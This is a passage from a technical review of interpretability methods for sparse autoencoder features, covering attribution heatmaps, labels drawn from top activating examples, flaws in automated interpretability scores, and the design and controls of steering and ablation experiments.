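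To find the cause, the researchers covered random parts of each picture and ran the model again, 8,000 times per explanation. They scored each region by the feature's average activation in the runs that left that region visible:

$$\text{score}(i) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\mathbf{x}\odot\mathbf{m}) \mid m_i = 1\right]$$

Here **x** is the picture, **m** is a random mask, mᵢ = 1 means that region i is visible, and f gives the feature's activation. The highest scores were on the animal, where the heatmap was dark.

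The masking results suggest that the feature depends on the rabbit. Someone who saw only the heatmap could instead conclude that the model recognizes rabbits by the grass around them, which would be a serious fault in a classifier. Fel and colleagues suggest that a model might store information about the rabbit on patches of grass because the information is still useful there, since the classifier they studied averages the vectors of all patches. The information might also survive if something partly hides the animal.

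These features occur in more than one model. *From Activation to Intervention* reports an "elsewhere" feature in DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. The paper's main comparison of different kinds of evidence excludes features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so it leaves out many of the features whose heatmaps are most misleading.

Other features don't correspond to any location in the image. DINOv2 has four register tokens, which are extra vectors for storing information about the whole image. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of features that fire only on these tokens and respond to properties such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. A heatmap over the image would be empty for these features, but attribution can still show which parts of the image make such features fire. Kim and colleagues describe a class-token feature for green images, and their attribution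 maps highlight green areas throughout the scene. *From Activation to Intervention* uses gradients for the same purpose and keeps the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the total attribution.

### How far to trust attribution

Attribution methods don't always agree with one another, and the best method depends on the model. Kim and colleagues tested many of them on 752 photographs, using two older image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. They checked how often the highest-scoring point in a map lay on the object that the classifier was supposed to recognize. The results for two of the methods show how much the model matters:

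| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| A version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the family AttnLRP belongs to | 86% | 54% |
| FullGrad, a method based on gradients | 80% | 94% |

These maps explain a classifier's answer rather than a feature's activation, so the percentages don't apply directly to features. But they show that a method can do well on one network and badly on another. Integrated Gradients was the most accurate method when Kim and colleagues traced influences between the layers of ResNet50.

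Another difficulty is that vision transformers have noisy gradients, which can lead researchers to pick worse features. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses gradients to select the features that matter for a classification, then checks how much of the model's output those features can reproduce. For CLIP, correcting for the noise raised the score from 52% to 82%.

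Even after choosing a method, researchers have to decide how to combine its scores into one number per patch. Kim and colleagues give an example in which one source has scores of 1 and −1 and another has 0.4 and 0.4. Adding the scores ranks the second source higher (0.8 against 0), but adding their absolute values ranks the first higher (2 against 0.8). For vision transformers, they square the scores, add them and take the square root. Squaring also discards the sign, so a patch that lowers a feature's activation could look as important as one that raises it.

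The insertion test also has a problem, because a few patches on a blank background look nothing like the photographs the model was trained on. A feature might stay off because the image is strange, or fire because of the sharp edges around the patches. The activation can also overshoot its original level. In the ResNet50 experiment, where Kim and colleagues restored internal concepts instead of patches, the target sometimes responded more strongly to some of the concepts than to the full set, because the selection left out concepts that suppressed it. Fast recovery therefore doesn't always mean that a method has found everything relevant.

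The random masks in the DINOv2 study are unnatural too, but they leave scattered parts of the picture in view and don't rely on gradients or relevance rules. Both approaches found causes away from the bright patches, so a flaw in one of them probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Individual maps deserve less confidence. The 2025 paper describes its explanations as causal, but Kim and colleagues call the insertion test a "proxy" and say they don't claim formal causal identification.

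Researchers can test simple features without attribution by making pictures that vary in only one respect. The *Residual replacement model* study drew curves at different angles and measured the activation of features that seemed to detect curves. Each feature responded most to a particular angle. This is stronger evidence than a map because the researchers changed the supposed cause themselves, but varying the cause would be much harder for something like despair.

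### Display choices that change the reading

A heatmap can mislead when the software scales the colours separately for each picture. Suppose a feature peaks at 20 in one picture and at 2 in another. On a shared scale the second picture looks faint, but on separate scales both have a bright red patch, and readers can't tell the strong activation from the weak one unless the numbers appear beside them. The difference matters because weak activations are often less specific, as they were for the Arabic feature in Bricken and colleagues' language model.

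Software may also hide weak activations to make the picture cleaner. If four patches have activations of 8, 3, 3 and 2, a cut-off at half the maximum leaves only the first one coloured. The feature then looks as if it responds to one spot, although the hidden patches add up to as much as the visible one. Such a display would misrepresent the "despair" feature, for example, because its activation is spread over several distant regions. Outlines around active patches also don't show how strongly each patch activates, and in *From Activation to Intervention* a language model predicted activations less accurately from outlines than from colours.

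The opposite mistake is to show too much of the picture. In the early layers of a vision transformer, a feature often fires on only a few patches, and sometimes on just one. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, whole pictures are uninformative for these features, and early features that had seemed impossible to interpret made sense once the researchers looked at the active patches. One first-layer feature detects L-shaped corners that fit neatly inside a patch, but doesn't fire when the corner falls across several patches. Whole pictures would be unlikely to reveal either that the feature detects corners or that it misses the split ones.

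Close-up patches work much less well for deep layers. For "Despair", the close-up would show only the floor. A display that works at every layer therefore needs the active patch, the whole picture and, for deep layers, an attribution map.

### Heatmaps of text

Language models also use attention, so a feature's activation on a coloured token may depend on other tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, those can only be earlier tokens. For example, one EleutherAI feature activates on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The heatmap colours "stop", but the activation also depends on the earlier word.

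A reader can often spot such a cause because it is in the same sentence, but a cause much earlier in the text is harder to find. The labelling pipeline of Paulo and colleagues uses passages of only 32 tokens, so it leaves out any earlier text that influenced the feature. Their fuzzing test checks where a feature fires but not which earlier tokens made it fire.

Tools for tracing features also exist for language models. The *Residual replacement model* study describes earlier work that maps how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers, for example when a model makes a verb agree with its subject. But Han and colleagues compared heatmaps with attribution only on images and left text for future work, and the follow-up also uses only images. The 14% figure therefore does not measure how often text heatmaps mislead.

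Using the insertion test on text would also require a substitute for the blank image. Deleting tokens changes the grammar and the positions of the remaining words, and filling the gaps with a placeholder produces text unlike the model's usual input. For a single feature, editing the suspected cause is easier. If "don't stop" activates the feature and "please stop" doesn't, the first word affects the activation, even though the heatmap never colours it.

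## Top examples: labels drawn from the strongest activations

One heatmap usually fits several labels, so researchers tend to narrow them down using the feature's top examples. These are quick to collect and often have something obvious in common, but they are a small and unusual sample. A feature that fires on one token in 1,000 will fire about 10,000 times in 10 million tokens of text, so a list of 20 top examples covers 0.2% of its firings. A label based on that list can be wrong about the other 99.8%, and about the inputs on which the feature doesn't fire.

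### The choice of text can change the label

The problem predates SAEs. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) studied neurons in BERT, a Google language model, and compared each neuron's top sentences across four text collections. The top sentences for neuron 221 looked like song titles in one collection, described historical events with dates in another, and suggested a different pattern in a third. Someone who used only one collection would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

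Annotators saw a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of the neurons, but each neuron averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections. They also saw patterns for 82% of random directions in BERT's vector space. They saw them in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences, so they weren't finding patterns everywhere. Sentences that lie far along most directions seem to resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction.

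The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's vector space and partly to the text collections, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences. If song titles activate a direction most strongly, they will fill the list of top examples for any collection that contains them, and other text will fill it for collections that don't. SAE features should be cleaner than neurons, so the figure of 2.5 patterns doesn't carry over to them, but the advice to check a label on several collections still applies.

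### Labels that are too broad

A label can fit every top example and still be too broad. For example, a feature might fire on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop". If "stop" occurs 1,000 times in a text, 100 of them in such phrases, the label "the word stop" correctly predicts all 100 firings and wrongly predicts 900 more. The label then has 100% recall (the share of firings it predicts) but 10% precision (the share of its predictions that are right).

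A label's precision is the same quantity as its feature's sensitivity. If a feature fires on only 10% of the inputs that fit its label, we can call the label too broad or the feature insensitive.

Most automated interpretability scores are good at detecting low recall and bad at detecting low precision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical test, in which a judge model reads the label and 100 passages, 50 that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. Random passages seldom contain the word "stop", so they would seldom show that a label like "the word stop" is too broad.

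The even split also hides how rare most features are. Suppose the judge recognizes 45 of the 50 activating passages and wrongly picks 5 of the 50 random ones. The label scores 0.9. In ordinary text, its precision depends on the feature's base rate π, the share of tokens on which the feature fires:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + a(1-\pi)}$$

Here r is the recall (0.9) and a is the false-alarm rate (0.1).

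| How often the feature fires | Precision of the label |
|---|---|
| 1 token in 2, as in the balanced test | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row, a million tokens contain 1,000 firings. Using the label, the judge correctly identifies 900 of them but also flags 99,900 tokens where the feature doesn't fire. Precision is higher when the judge assesses whole passages, because a passage has more chances to activate the feature than a single token does. With 32-token passages, at most 3.2% would activate it, and precision could reach only 23%.

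Even a judge that makes no mistakes on 50 random passages could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, which is enough for false alarms to far outnumber the true firings of a rare feature.

### Features that miss inputs fitting their label

When a feature fails to fire on text that fits its label, the label may be wrong or the feature may be missing text it should fire on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested the feature without using its label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature, with the activating tokens marked, and asked for new passages of the same kind. If the originals all mention watermelons, the model writes ten more about watermelons. If the feature fires on seven of the ten, its sensitivity is 0.7.

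They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But among 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Eight features that scored above 0.9 didn't fire on any. For three of these eight, the cause may be the new passages, which began with the relevant words and so gave the model no earlier text to use.

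A blind check suggests that most of the failures are real. Annotators who did not know where the passages came from compared 62 failed passages with the originals and rated 79% indistinguishable, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

The 6% applies only to fairly common and simple features. The researchers drew 10,000 features and kept the 2,061 that had enough examples and still fired on shortened excerpts. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000. Enlarging the dictionary to get more specific features may therefore also produce less dependable ones.

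One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the text that both describe. It happens because SAE training penalises activations. Suppose mathematical text adds the direction (1, 0) to the model's activity, and algebra adds a further (0, 1), so that text about algebra gives (1, 1). An SAE could rebuild this vector from a "mathematics" feature and an "algebra" feature, each with an activation of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. If the algebra feature instead had the direction (0.71, 0.71), it could rebuild the vector alone with an activation of 1.41, at a penalty of 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, and the mathematics feature stays off when the text is about algebra. Someone reading that feature's top examples, which would come from geometry or calculus, would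 still label it "mathematics".

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in Gemma 2 9B. One feature fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. Each feature looks reasonable alone, and an expert noticed the problem only when comparing the two.

A standard test is unlikely to detect such gaps, because its random passages would seldom include algebra or the word "state".

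### One label for many features

Even an accurate label may fail to distinguish a feature from others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined the labels that human experts had given to 722 features from two language models in an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features at 18 different sites in the models.

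McCann measures how far a label narrows the choice of feature. If N is the number of features and nₐ is the number with label a, the information that labels supply, in bits, is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

With four features, two of which share a label, this gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. For the 722 features, it gives 6.65 bits out of 9.5. The missing 2.85 bits are the information needed to choose among about seven features.

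Some of this repetition is harmless. Each layer has its own SAE, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers, so adding the layer to the label ("plural nouns, layer 5") would narrow the choice. Of the 106 labels that the experts used more than once, 60 span at least two layers. Repetition within a layer is more troublesome for someone choosing a feature to steer or monitor. For example, ten features at a single site all have the label "she".

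McCann expects automated labels to repeat more often but didn't test this. Ronge and colleagues found a subtler problem with automated labels in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. More than 150 features across its layers have labels that mention coffee. Most of these labels are worded differently, but the differences in wording don't reliably show how the features differ. The researchers took five coffee features from one layer and chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for a label about cafés and "Pinot Noir" for one about wine and coffee. They scaled each feature's activations by its own maximum. The feature with the matching label was the most active in only two of the five sets.

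Automated scores don't reflect this because the judge evaluates one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" predicts one feature's activations well, it will probably do almost as well for many of the other 100 features.

### Features that also fire on something unrelated

Ronge and colleagues took their title from a feature labelled "references to coffee" that fires on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Coffee is far more common than coffins in ordinary text, so coffins would probably be rare or absent among the feature's top examples. Another feature, with a label about Morocco, also fires on "morsel" and "morals". A third, with a label about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, fires just as readily on exposure in photography.

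The steering results matched the activations, not the labels. Given a prompt about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when the researchers steered the "coffee" feature with a coefficient of −20. The feature seems to influence a string of letters but not the idea of a coffin. Steering against the "exposure" feature likewise removed the word from a sentence about camera settings, and the model wrote about how a picture looks instead.

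Other steering results are harder to interpret. A feature labelled "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at three strengths, but never to a pigeon. With a tennis feature, a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. The labels could be wrong, or they could correctly describe the inputs that activate the features but not the features' effects on the output.

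In the most extreme mismatch, a feature whose label refers to discussions of climate change fires on almost 97% of all tokens. A list of top examples can't show this, though the feature's firing rate would.

Ronge and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so their study shows that these faults exist in a widely available set of SAEs, but not how common they are. They also found features whose labels fitted both the activations and the effects of steering, including one for regret, mourning and sadness.

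An automated score can stay high despite such a fault. Suppose 4% of the passages that activate the "coffee" feature mention coffins. About two of the 50 activating test passages would then mention them, and if the judge got both wrong, the score would drop by only 0.02.

### Random networks can also score well

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a high score shows that a feature is a real part of what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights, which have learned nothing. They then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE. In many settings the scores were similar, so a high score alone does not show that a feature reflects something the model learned.

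They also ran a control that gave a word a new random vector every time it appeared. Scores fell to about chance, which helps explain the main result. A network with random weights still gives each word a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a feature for "dog" even if the network has learned nothing about dogs. The label "the word dog" would be correct as an input-side label. A high score can show that a label predicts activations, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it. Whether high-scoring features steer better is a separate question.

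The features differed in ways the scores did not reflect. Most features in the random networks fired on only one or a few distinct tokens, however deep the layer, while deeper features in the trained models fired on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract things.

Defenders of SAEs can point to results in which trained models do better than random ones. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their own smaller models, and they mention a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that several interpretability researchers accept the random-network result but think the labelling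 and scoring pipeline explains part of it, which would defend SAEs more than the scores.

Korznikov and colleagues used a different baseline. They kept the trained model, Gemma 2 2B, but restricted what the SAE could learn. In the version that did best, each decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point. Its features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal SAE of the same type.

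This version is less random than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Two random directions in this model typically score about 0.02, so a direction could stay "close" and still move a long way towards something meaningful. The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when a feature fires, which is what the labels describe. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This is the fairer test of whether random features are easy to label. It shows that many are not, though 30% is still a lot for features with random firing patterns.

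The small gap between 0.88 and 0.90 also comes from a single run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of SAE tests and found that two fail and the rest are noisier and worse at distinguishing good SAEs from bad ones than the field assumes.

Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on artificial data where they knew the true features. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. They present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves, but this experiment gives some reason to doubt both.

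### Finding the source of a bad label

A low score can come from a problem with the feature or with the label, and *DECODE*, an interactive tool, helps people tell which. Three language models each write a label for a feature, and the tool scores each label in three ways. It also shows the user passages from four levels of activation strength.

The tool's user first compares features with similar decoder directions to find arbitrary divisions, like the one between "state" and other words that start with "sta". Next, the user judges whether the labels match the passages. If a label doesn't match, the user decides whether it leaves out a pattern in the wording, leaves out one in the context, or fails because there is no pattern, which the tool calls "noisy activation". A classifier then extends these judgements to features nobody has inspected.

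Kim, Lee and colleagues had three experts use the tool on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. In the experts' results, 45% to 51% of features were in the well-explained group and 43% to 46% were in the noisy group. If this is right, most bad labels come from features that have no simple description, and better instructions for the labelling models would not help much.

The percentages are rough, because each expert judged only 85 to 106 features by hand and the classifier labelled the rest. The researchers compared the results with one author's careful judgements of 233 features, made with help from a language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29. "Noisy" may also be the wrong word for some of these features. The feature that promotes words about reputation, which Paulo and colleagues found in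 the same model, fires in so many situations that its passages could easily look unrelated.

A version of the tool that relied on automated scores alone put 58% of the noisy features in the well-explained group. The experts correctly identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features.

People can also persuade themselves that a label fits. One expert read the suggested labels before the passages and later reclassified three features from badly explained to well explained. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend that users look for a pattern in the passages first.

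### Choosing better examples

A simple improvement is to include weaker activations, as Bricken and colleagues did in 2023 and *DECODE* does now. Other researchers have measured the benefit for features of image models. Weak examples can reveal meanings that are missing from the strongest ones, but they also contain more noise. Most of the tokens that barely activated the Arabic-script feature weren't Arabic, so a labelling model that gave every example equal weight might write a vague label. Showing it the activation strengths would let it write "Arabic script, at high activations".

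Finding labels that are too broad requires near misses, which are inputs that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Weak activations don't help, because the feature still fires on them. "Please stop" is a near miss for the "don't stop" feature, and it rules out the label "the word stop." McCann describes work by Ma and colleagues that proposes using negatives similar in meaning to the activating text. The method of Tian and colleagues could also supply near misses, since every generated passage that fails to activate the feature is one. When Tian and colleagues added automated labels to their instructions, the new passages activated the features less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

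For labels that fit many features, McCann proposes drawing the negatives from a feature's neighbours. The judge sees two passages, one that activates only the feature being tested and one that activates only a similar feature, and uses the label to decide which is which. The label "plural nouns" would do no better than chance if the similar feature was also for plural nouns. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes about 32 times as much work as an ordinary test, and McCann has not yet tried it. Another proposal, which takes less work, is to divide each score by the number of features that share the label. This would reduce a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01, even though the label may be accurate, and a labelling model could avoid the penalty by changing a word.

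Some checks take almost no effort. The firing rate would have revealed the problem with the "climate change" feature. Heap and colleagues want researchers to routinely report a score from a random network, which shows how much of a result comes from the text alone.

Absorption is a fault in the feature itself, so better examples can't fix it. They can only lead to a more accurate label, such as "words beginning with 'sta', except 'state'". That label is awkward, but an auditor can see from it which inputs the feature will miss.

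## Interventions: what steering and ablation can and cannot confirm

Only an intervention can test what a feature does to the output. But "we steered the feature" can describe many different experiments, and in some of them steering along almost any direction would visibly change the output.

### Choices that affect the result

If the decoder direction is scaled to length 1, the steering coefficient is the length of the push, which is meaningful only relative to the length of the activity vector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports average activity vector lengths of about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B. A coefficient of 10 is therefore more than a quarter of the average length in Llama but less than 1% of it in Qwen.

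Adding a large steering vector also changes the direction of the original vector. In Qwen's answers, the vectors have an average length of about 840. Adding a vector of length 1,000 at right angles to one of that length produces a vector of length √(840² + 1,000²) ≈ 1,306, or 1.55 times the original. Its cosine similarity to the original is 0.64. The later layers may rarely receive vectors like this in normal use.

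The right steering coefficient also differs between features. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest coefficient that raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate on a set of safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. Among 100 features from one SAE, 88 needed a coefficient between 2 and 10, and the other 12 did not produce that increase at any coefficient up to 20. Features with close neighbours among the decoder directions tended to need smaller coefficients, probably because steering along one direction also steers partly along its neighbours. Using the same coefficient for every feature would therefore make some features look inert and others look powerful partly because of their neighbours.

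Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. Many steer all of them, including the user's question, which may change how the model reads the question as well as how it answers. In *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), steering some features made Gemma 3 4B drop a character it was playing and speak as an AI assistant. In longer conversations this happened only when the steering covered at least part of a user's message, so a test that steered only the model's replies would have missed the effect.

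Ablation tests whether the model's output on a given input depends on the feature, so it can only have an effect where the feature is active. Steering tests whether the feature's direction can produce an effect, including one that the feature never has at its normal strength.

Finally, the conclusion depends on how accurately the outputs are judged. Khan and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword classifier that caught only 57.5% of them. Danilov and colleagues had a language model compare 72 steered outputs per feature with 36 unsteered ones, and on a sample of outputs its judgments matched a human annotator's 92% of the time. A judge this accurate can establish that the outputs changed in a certain way, but not that the change is specific to the feature, because the comparison doesn't include outputs steered along other directions.

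### The usable range and effects on other subjects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure these effects with standard tests. The team steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test stayed close to normal for all 29. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

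Even inside the range, features affected subjects that their labels don't mention. Raising a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

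If the team had asked only about abortion, the anti-abortion label would have looked fully confirmed. Testing a feature on its labelled subject can show that it affects that subject, but researchers also need to ask unrelated questions to find out whether it affects others. On the bias result, Anthropic points out that its automatic labels gave the topic of the activating text, which doesn't determine whether steering will make the model more or less biased.

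These results come from 29 features out of millions, and the team estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. The tests were also multiple choice, so they could not detect a decline in the quality of longer text.

### One feature at several strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen argue that researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one strength, which covers a single cell of a larger grid. The grid's columns are steering coefficients, and its rows are what the researcher steers: one feature, several features together, or a random direction.

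To find features to test, the researchers asked each model personal questions, such as what fascinates it, and made practical requests, such as for a tomato soup recipe. Qwen answered the personal questions with a narrow philosophical vocabulary. The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on those answers and labelled each feature from its top examples.

One Qwen feature was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because its top examples often began with the model denying that it has thoughts or emotions. The researchers steered this feature while the model answered eight questions about its identity, with 12 answers to each question at each coefficient.

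| Steering coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers a standard detector flagged as broken | Word variety relative to unsteered | Answers without heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1 | 92.7% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| +1,000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Word variety is the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words. An answer counts as free of heavy repetition if this ratio is at least 0.60 and no sequence of five words occurs twice.

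Turning the feature either up or down made disclaimers rarer. If the label described the feature's effect, turning the feature up should have produced at least as many disclaimers as before. At +500 the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation, and at +1,000 it repeated words about contemplation in loops. Someone who tested only −1,000 would have seen the disclaimers almost disappear and taken the label as confirmed.

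The contemplative voice is weak evidence for a second meaning, because only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition. The original label may also have been poor. When the researchers gave the feature's four top examples to two fresh copies of Claude, both described introspective reflection, and neither mentioned disclaimers. That description is much closer to the answers at +500 than the original label is.

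Gemma's feature 3997, which has a similar label about disclaimers and comparisons with humans, is a cleaner example. At a coefficient of −200, disclaimers fell from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, while answers in which the model spoke as "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Word variety was 0.98 of normal, 88.9% of the answers were free of heavy repetition, and the detector flagged none of them.

This result doesn't contradict the label as directly as the paper suggests. Turning down a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, and it did. Every answer used the "we" voice and at least 61% also had a disclaimer, so the voice did not simply replace the disclaimers. The experiment also couldn't test whether the feature adds disclaimers, because almost every unsteered answer already had one. The label fails because it gives no hint of the "we" voice, which a reader would discover only by steering. The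 result rests on only 36 answers to three questions.

### Telling a change of meaning from breakdown

A curve that rises and then falls doesn't prove that a feature has two meanings. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested two more Qwen features for comparison and counted the outputs that contained philosophical vocabulary.

| Steering coefficient | "Humans creating art" | "Metaphysical questions" |
|---|---|---|
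| −1,000 | 0% | 2.8% |
| −500 | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 48.6% |
| +500 | 98.6% | 51.4% |
| +1,000 | 91.7% | 1.4% |

The art feature responds steadily until steering nears the maximum. The metaphysics feature's effect seems to reverse at +1,000, but 88.9% of those outputs are word loops or jumbled text, which lack philosophy because they have almost no meaningful content. A researcher who didn't read the outputs or measure their quality could easily report this damage as a second effect.

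The standard detector caught this failure but missed others. It flags an output that has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row or repeats a character at least 21 times in a row. Steered models often repeat whole phrases instead, as Qwen did with "I ponder on the nature of self-examination and its implications". Such repetition doesn't put the same word twice in a row, so the detector passed every answer at +500, even though word variety had fallen by more than half.

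Word variety also misses some problems. In one set of outputs, it was 0.95 of normal even though the detector flagged 30.6% of the outputs, so researchers need both measures.

Another common check measures the steered text's surprise, or how poorly the unsteered model predicts it, on the assumption that nonsense is hard to predict. In this study, the check rejected some fluent text and passed some nonsense, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and a change of voice is not, even when the text is fluent. The paper set the limit at twice the surprise of normal text. The contemplative answers failed at 6.8 times, while strings of single words separated by commas passed at 1.3 times.

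The researchers then generated 12,000 outputs to screen all 50 top-ranked Qwen features for any that lost their usual vocabulary at some coefficient while the text stayed fluent. Their rule selected one feature, the one with the comma-separated words. They also searched for the fluent-seeming outputs whose vocabulary had changed most, but reviewers rejected all ten leading candidates as repetitive.

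The screen found no further clean case, but it can't show that such features are rare, because the text was already repetitive by the time steering was strong enough to change Qwen's vocabulary. Gemma and Llama stay fluent under stronger effects, but the researchers have not yet screened them. The rule also could not have detected the disclaimer feature, since the vocabulary it tracked became more common at +500.

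Some researchers remove broken outputs before they calculate an intervention's effect. Khan and colleagues, for example, discarded about 24% of outputs at one layer. Filtering keeps nonsense from counting as a change in behaviour, but it also makes the intervention look less disruptive than it was. Reporting the share of discarded outputs next to the effect avoids this.

### Comparing features with random directions

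Steering in a random direction can also change what a model writes. Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B with 50 random directions in each of three layers, scaled to the strengths they used for real features. They counted an effect as consistent if it appeared in at least 10 of 12 outputs in at least two of six groups. By this standard, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions in the three layers had a consistent effect.

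Random directions and real features had different kinds of effects. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across most groups of prompts, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. Random directions sometimes made the text sound melancholic or atmospheric, but none made the model revert to its assistant persona. A consistent change is therefore poor evidence for a label, much weaker than a specific change that no random direction reproduces.

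Steering experiments need more than one random direction as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the open model OLMo with a direction meant to control how often its outputs were categorized as "social". A random direction lowered that rate by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest steering strengths. The intended direction changed the rate much more, but a different random direction might have raised it or left it unchanged.

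Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down three Qwen features together: the disclaimer feature, one for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. On practical requests, the model kept the form of a recipe or set of instructions but filled it with invented codes, such as "Level: Beginner (Vc. 100+)". They used random directions to interpret this result. Turning down only one of the features at the same coefficient left most answers to these requests intact.

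That comparison is unfair because adding three directions together makes a longer vector than using one. Three perpendicular directions of length 1 add up to a vector of length √3 ≈ 1.73. These three overlap slightly, so their sum has length 1.91, and a joint coefficient of −500 produces a vector about as long as one feature at −955. The researchers therefore compared the joint intervention with single features and random directions at −1,000. They also made five triples of unrelated features with nearly the same combined length.

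| What the researchers steered | Outputs with placeholder text | Flagged as broken | Word variety relative to unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five unrelated triples, −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

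The standard detector finds at least as much damage from the random directions and the unrelated triples, so damage in general isn't specific to the three features, although the placeholder text is. The difference in placeholder text is probably larger than the counts show, because all seven joint outputs look like real placeholder text when read by eye, but only one of the six random outputs does.

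The evidence that the features have this effect only together is weaker. The range of plausible rates for the joint push overlaps the range for the single feature, and six of the seven outputs came from two prompts. In Llama, turning down three features broke 20.8% of practical answers, while turning down one feature with a push of the same size broke 12.5%, and the outputs were equally repetitive in both cases. Most of the apparent effect of combining features in Llama therefore seems to come from the larger push. Random pushes of the same size broke no answers, so the direction mattered in Llama too.

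Matching the size of the push also changes the results of turning features up. At +500, the three features together produced philosophical vocabulary in 88.9% of Qwen's practical answers, while the philosophy feature alone produced it in none. When the philosophy feature alone was raised to +1,000, a push about as large as the joint one, it produced that vocabulary in 55.6%.

### When an ablation seems to do nothing

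If ablating a feature doesn't change the model's behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the feature has no effect. Suppose two features each add 4 to the score for the word "coffee", and the model writes the word whenever the total exceeds 3. Ablating either feature leaves a total of 4, so the model still writes "coffee". In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that ablating one feature rarely changed behaviour they knew was tied to it. They attribute this partly to features that share the same information and partly to the model's ability to recover it from other tokens. They chose steering instead because it adds a signal and doesn't depend on removing every copy of the information.

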